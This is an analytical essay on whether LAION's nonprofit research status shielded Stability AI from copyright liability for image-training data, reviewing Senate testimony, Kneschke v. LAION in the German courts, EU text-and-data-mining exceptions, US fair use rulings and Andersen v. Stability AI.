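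The defence is accurate about what LAION distributes, but LAION did copy the pictures to score them. It then made a second download of the pictures that passed, to build the search index, though it says it did not keep them. It also gave away a program, img2dataset, that could fetch every picture on the list in a week using ten computers. Giving someone the list and the program is legally different from giving them the pictures, but for an artist the practical difference is small.

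### Stability AI's defence

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Brooks told the subcommittee that Stability AI trained on open datasets, which the public could inspect, and that fair use permitted the training. He said the 5-billion-image dataset respected robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. When Senator Hirono asked about payment for the basic training data, he replied that "there is no arrangement in place".

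The robots.txt answer doesn't establish that artists consented. Brooks himself described the file as a way for a site to make itself available for "ancillary purposes, such as search engine indexing". A site that let crawlers in so that people could find it through Google had not thereby agreed to AI training. The website's operator also writes the file, and the operator is often not the artist. LAION makes a similar leap in its datasheet, saying that it followed robots.txt and "thus users consent to their sites being crawled".

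Artists with their own sites were in a somewhat better position. The artists' complaint traces one of Ortiz's drawings in the dataset, *Serf and Greyhounds*, to her personal website, with her own caption. In principle, a robots.txt file could have kept crawlers off the site, but she would have had to add one before LAION started work, when she had no reason to.

Brooks relied on fair use in both his opening statement and his written answers, and did not claim a research exemption. When Senator Tillis asked whether Stability AI had sought licences from copyright owners, Brooks repeated the fair-use argument without saying yes or no. He described LAION as a nonprofit when he explained where the data came from, but drew no legal conclusion from that status. He mentioned the text-and-data-mining rules of the EU, Japan and Singapore only for comparison, as reforms with "similar effects to fair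 use".

This counts a little against the idea that Stability AI supported a nonprofit to hide behind its research status, since a company that had done so might be expected to mention that status when senators asked about copyright. But Brooks was speaking about American law, which has no research exemption like Europe's, so his silence doesn't tell us what the company would argue in Europe. On consent, he did fall back on how somebody else had collected the data. That is close to the loss of accountability that worried Baio, even if it gave Stability AI no legal protection.

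### Was the research a pretext?

LAION's stated aim is unlikely to have been a pretext, because its founders announced it and published a large dataset before Stability AI is known to have supported them. Researchers also used the data, including the Munich group, which trained an earlier model on part of LAION-400M. By the time Buschek and Thorp wrote, other publications had cited the LAION-5B paper 1,331 times.

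The best evidence for Ortiz's charge is the ties between LAION's members and AI companies. Besides Rombach and Beaumont, the artists' complaint lists Katherine Crowson, who co-wrote the LAION-5B paper, as a Stability AI engineer. But people in this field often work for a company and do unpaid projects on the side. A German court has rejected the argument that such jobs make LAION itself commercial, according to *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights*.

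LAION knew there were legal risks. Schuhmann consulted lawyers before he began assembling the data. In his 2021 post on LAION-400M, he mentions a 10-terabyte version with the pictures included, which LAION kept for internal use "due to licensing issues". This shows that LAION was careful about what it could lawfully distribute itself, but it isn't evidence that LAION wanted to protect companies.

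Stability AI's motives are harder to judge. Mostaque's interest was commercial from the start, and he doesn't seem to have hidden it. Nobody outside the company knows why he helped a nonprofit when he could have had his own staff gather the links. A contribution of $10,000 looks more like help for a project already under way than the price of a commission. But Schuhmann told Bloomberg that the data was easy to get, since "even we" could do it on perhaps $10,000 from donors. If it was that cheap, Stability AI didn't need a nonprofit to save money. Most likely, Mostaque supported LAION because it already had working software and months of unpaid labour behind it, so this was quicker than starting again. He may also have wanted legal cover, but the small sums involved can't establish that.

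Internal documents could show why Stability AI funded LAION. The clearest proof of data laundering would be a message in which someone at the company preferred a nonprofit because courts would treat its copying more leniently. Legal advice to put a research label on a dataset meant for a product, or an agreement giving the company control over what LAION collected, would be nearly as damaging. Such records can come out in US lawsuits, where each side can demand the other's files. Mostaque's public boasts are about how much he gave, so they don't establish his motive.

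## What courts and officials have said about research datasets used commercially

German courts have ruled twice that LAION was allowed to copy a photograph while making LAION-5B, but they did not decide in either case whether a company may train a model on the dataset. The United States has no research exemption that a company could rely on, so a company has to defend its own copying as fair use. So far, labeling a dataset as research has given much more legal protection to the people who make it than to the companies that train on it.

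### The two EU exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers researchers and applies even if the copyright owner objects. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, but owners can opt out. For works on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Germany adopted the two exceptions in 2021 as sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

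A research organisation need not be a university, but it must meet conditions such as pursuing non-commercial purposes. German law comes closest to a rule against data laundering where it denies the exception to an organisation that works with a private company that has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued LAION to stop it from copying one of his pictures for AI training datasets. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021 to check whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION argued that its copy was only temporary, that the copying was data mining, and that Kneschke had implicitly consented.

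The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024. It rejected the argument about temporary copies, because LAION had downloaded the picture deliberately and had programmed any later deletion. But it accepted the research exception, reasoning that gathering data counts as research if the aim is to learn something from the data later. The court found that publishing the dataset free of charge was enough to show that LAION's aim was both research and non-commercial. It considered it irrelevant that companies might also train on the dataset.

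That test is lenient enough that a nonprofit could meet it by giving away a dataset that researchers find useful, even if most users were companies.

On 10 December 2025 Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. The court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes making the dataset as applied research. The judges also accepted a second defence for LAION, the general exception open to anyone. The lower court had doubted this defence because it was inclined to treat the agency's ban as a valid opt-out. The appeal judges disagreed because the ban was in ordinary prose and Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret such text in 2021. According to heise online's *AI Training*, they did not think that a program able to compare pictures with captions could necessarily evaluate long terms of use. They also held that Kneschke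 was not entitled to payment, because the legislature had chosen not to require it.

The second defence weakens the laundering charge, at least for pictures like Kneschke's. If the appeal court is right, Stability AI could have downloaded his preview in Germany and compared it with its caption without a nonprofit's help. The research label made a difference only where an owner had opted out in machine-readable form, because LAION could ignore an opt-out that would have bound a company. Few artists can have opted out this way by late 2021, when the German rule was only months old.

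(The same ban might count as a valid opt-out today. The court tied its answer to the technology available at the time of the download, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, a law firm's summary.)

The general exception puts a burden on artists. Freelens, a German photographers' association, published a statement objecting that authors now have to opt out "actively and technically correctly" to keep their rights, which overwhelms many of the self-employed. Ortiz has a similar complaint about opt-outs, and it applies whether a company or a nonprofit does the copying.

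### How the courts treated LAION's ties to Stability AI

Kneschke argued that LAION should lose the research exception because a company had financed the dataset and filled important positions at LAION with its employees. The published judgment omits the company's name, but Open Future's *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024) identifies it as Stability AI. Kneschke pointed to a LAION co-founder who was the company's head of machine learning operations and another member who was a research scientist there. The regional court held that these two people's jobs did not prove that the company had a decisive influence on LAION's research. It added that Kneschke had not claimed that the company got preferential access to the dataset.

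He also produced a chat from 2021 in which a co-founder of LAION had supposedly agreed to give a company early access to an earlier, smaller dataset for $5,000. LAION did not dispute that the chat was genuine. This is the most awkward evidence in the case, because paying for early access is much closer to a purchase than donating computing time is. The court left open whether the chat meant this, and whether a promise of early access would count as preferential access, because nothing showed that the payer controlled LAION. The payer's name is also missing, but the court distinguished the payer from the companies that LAION's members worked for, so it was probably not Stability AI.

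The appeal court reached the same result. According to Bird & Bird, it held that supplying computing power or making a small payment does not give a company control over a research agenda. Employees of Stability AI or Google could also be members of LAION, as long as they did not control it on their employers' behalf.

A nonprofit loses its exemption only if both the influence and the preferential access are present. A company could pay for most of a dataset and plan from the start to build a product with it, and the nonprofit would keep its exemption if it ran the project itself and released the data to everyone at once. Ortiz would presumably see this as the loophole. One can also defend the rule, since the company's money buys it little advantage if its competitors get the same data at the same time.

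Kneschke also had the burden of proof, and a litigant in Germany has much less power than one in the United States to demand the other side's files. The rulings therefore establish that he failed to prove that a company controlled LAION, but they are weaker evidence that no company did.

### Training is a separate act

The regional court distinguished between making a dataset, training a model on it, and generating pictures with the model, and only the first was in dispute. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, described the appeal ruling in the same way in a press release, which the picture-agency association CEPIC republished as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Under that ruling, comparing a picture with its caption was already data mining, so it did not matter whether later training would also qualify.

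Bird & Bird's headline, that the court "confirms AI training was permitted", therefore overstates the ruling. The firm reports that the judges also read the general exception as covering generative AI training. They may well have done so, but Kneschke's claim did not depend on that reading.

Stability AI would need the general exception for its own downloads in Germany and would have to respect any valid opt-out, including one that LAION had been free to ignore. In principle, this requirement closes much of the supposed loophole, because it applies to any company that downloads the pictures.

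Courts have not settled whether the general exception covers training at all. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics, a Munich regional court held that the exception covers copying to prepare training data but not copying during the training itself (LG München I, 2025). An appeal is before Munich's higher court. If the ruling stands, a company could not use this exception for the training itself, even if the artist had never opted out.

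Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, has since leaned the other way in a case about Google's chatbot (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considered the questions about training hypothetical but discussed them anyway. He found that training involves copying but does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably prejudice their owners. This supports applying the mining exception to training. Such opinions are influential but do not bind the court.

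Paul Keller of Open Future, a think tank that favours open data, concluded from the first Hamburg ruling that Kneschke had sued the wrong party and would have done better against Stability AI. His argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because it relied on the lower court's view of the opt-out. He also noted that suing Stability AI would raise the question of which country's law applies, because the company is based outside the EU.

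Jurisdiction may protect companies more than the research exemption does. A German photographer could easily sue LAION in Hamburg, where it was based, but a company can train its models in another country.

In another GEMA case, the Munich court held the American music generator Suno liable for training that took place in the United States, after considering US fair use law. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), GEMA could bring that claim in Germany because of German law on collecting societies. An individual artist may not have the same option.

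### The pending appeal in Germany

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that LAION's download was a copy and said that only the dataset was at issue, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report carried by Unternehmen-Heute. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large quantities of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture at a time with one caption. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining.

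Koch also said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Six days later, Preiss reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) that the judges were poised to do so, and that the questions might include the research exemption. A decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If the judges refer the case, a final answer could take years.

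### Fair use in the United States

American courts assess fair use separately for each use of a work, so one user's fair use of a dataset does not protect the next user. The Supreme Court wrote in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) that the same copying "may be fair when used for one purpose but not another". LAION would have a fairly good argument for its own copying, since it charged nothing and published links instead of pictures. A company that downloads those pictures to build a product has a different purpose and must justify its copying separately.

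In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a commercial copy shop could not defend its sale of course readers by pointing to the students' educational purpose. The same reasoning would count against a company that cited LAION's research purpose to defend its own commercial use, though the parallel is imperfect because the shop sold exact copies of what it had copied and an image generator mostly doesn't.

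*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* involved something closer to outsourcing. Ross, a legal search start-up, trained its system on memos from a contractor whose lawyers had drawn on the copyrighted summaries in the Westlaw database. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair-use defence, even though someone else had prepared the material, and Ross appealed. Because the contractor was a business, the ruling didn't address whether labelling a dataset as research would protect a company that used it commercially.

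Two California rulings from June 2025 differ on how to treat data collection. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup judged training and collection separately, finding that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, which was training. A company that trained from LAION's links might prefer Chhabria's approach, because a legitimate training purpose can help justify the download. Under either approach, the court would look at the company's own purpose.

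Using a nonprofit's list does protect a company from one kind of claim. LAION made the copies needed to score the pictures, so an artist who objects to those copies has to take it up with LAION.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan filed a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco in January 2023, and other artists joined later. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, a company that helped develop Stable Diffusion. The artists did not sue LAION. In their amended complaint, they describe LAION as the source of the training images and allege that the companies infringed by copying those images and building products from them. The main copyright claims do not depend on Stability AI's funding of LAION or on the staff they shared.

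On 12 August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the central copyright claims proceed against all four companies. These included the claim that Stability AI, by distributing Stable Diffusion, had induced others to infringe. He found it plausible that the model was built to a significant extent on copyrighted works and that it could call up copies or protected elements of them. He dismissed other claims, including those about the removal of copyright information from images.

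The companies objected that the artists had not identified each work used in training. Orrick wrote in the order that the artists did not need that much detail at this stage, partly because the LAION datasets were so large. This helps artists who can find their work in LAION-5B but can't see which subset a company trained on. The rule applies only to complaints, however, and the artists will need better evidence at trial.

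Ortiz called the order a huge win on Twitter. She was right that it let the copyright claims go forward and opened the way to demands for internal documents. She also wrote that companies using Stable Diffusion or "LAION like datasets" could now be liable for infringement. The word "could" makes this claim defensible, but the claim suggests more than the order decided. Orrick had to assume the artists' factual allegations were true, and he did not rule on fair use. He also did not hold that using a LAION dataset is unlawful or that LAION's research status was a sham. Other companies that trained on such datasets were not parties to the case, so the order did not bind them.

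A later schedule put the trial in April 2027.

### The US Copyright Office

The Copyright Office raised the question behind Ortiz's charge in August 2023, when it began a study of AI. It asked the public how fair use should apply when someone makes a dataset or model for non-commercial research and others later adapt it for commercial use. It also asked whether it matters if a for-profit AI developer paid for the research. Both questions apply quite well to Stability AI and LAION.

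The U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. In its view, non-commercial research is likely to be fair if the resulting system does not reproduce parts of the works. At the other extreme, it wrote, a commercial developer who copies huge numbers of works to make competing material, especially after getting them illegally, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries".

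Under this approach, LAION would be near the favourable end and a company selling an image generator much further from it, even if both had downloaded the same pictures. Stability AI could still reply that it took the pictures from the open web and not from a pirate site. The report is guidance and does not bind the courts. It also describes government intervention in the market for training licences as premature, which offers little support for Ortiz's hope that Congress would act soon.

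### Do scholars see a gap?

Matthew Sag, the law professor who testified alongside Ortiz, would say that it hardly matters in the United States whether a dataset came through a nonprofit, because his argument about what he calls non-expressive use applies to companies as well as universities. A search engine or a plagiarism detector copies whole works to extract information about them, not to deliver their creative content to an audience, and American courts have accepted this kind of copying several times. Sag argues that training a model is usually similar, because the model learns patterns from many works and does not normally reproduce any one of them. The argument is weaker where a model does reproduce its training images, as Stable Diffusion sometimes did.

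The German scholar Haimo Schack rejects a similar distinction in European law. He argues that the general mining exception covers only information hidden in the data, whereas scraping for AI uses the creative content itself, ultimately to make competing products. On that view, a court should consider the whole chain from scraping to product, including what the dataset is for. Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober, a lawyer and a computer scientist, also argue that the exception doesn't cover training generative models, but they accept that it may cover making a dataset. On their view, a company would be acting unlawfully if it trained a generative model on LAION's dataset, even if LAION had made the dataset lawfully.

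The Hamburg Regional Court rejected Schack's view for two reasons. It said nobody making a dataset can know how well the training will go or what the finished model will produce, so a general intention to generate pictures one day is too vague a basis for deciding whether the dataset is lawful. It also said his view would prohibit data mining altogether, because somebody might always use the results to train a model that competes with human authors.

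The second reply is strong, but the first is less convincing for LAION-5B. LAION's founders started work after seeing DALL-E, so image generation was a foreseeable use of their data from the beginning. The court accepted that a dataset's makers may have that use in mind, but still judged the dataset separately from what others would do with it. An artist who objects to the training therefore has to find a company to sue and a court that will hear the case.
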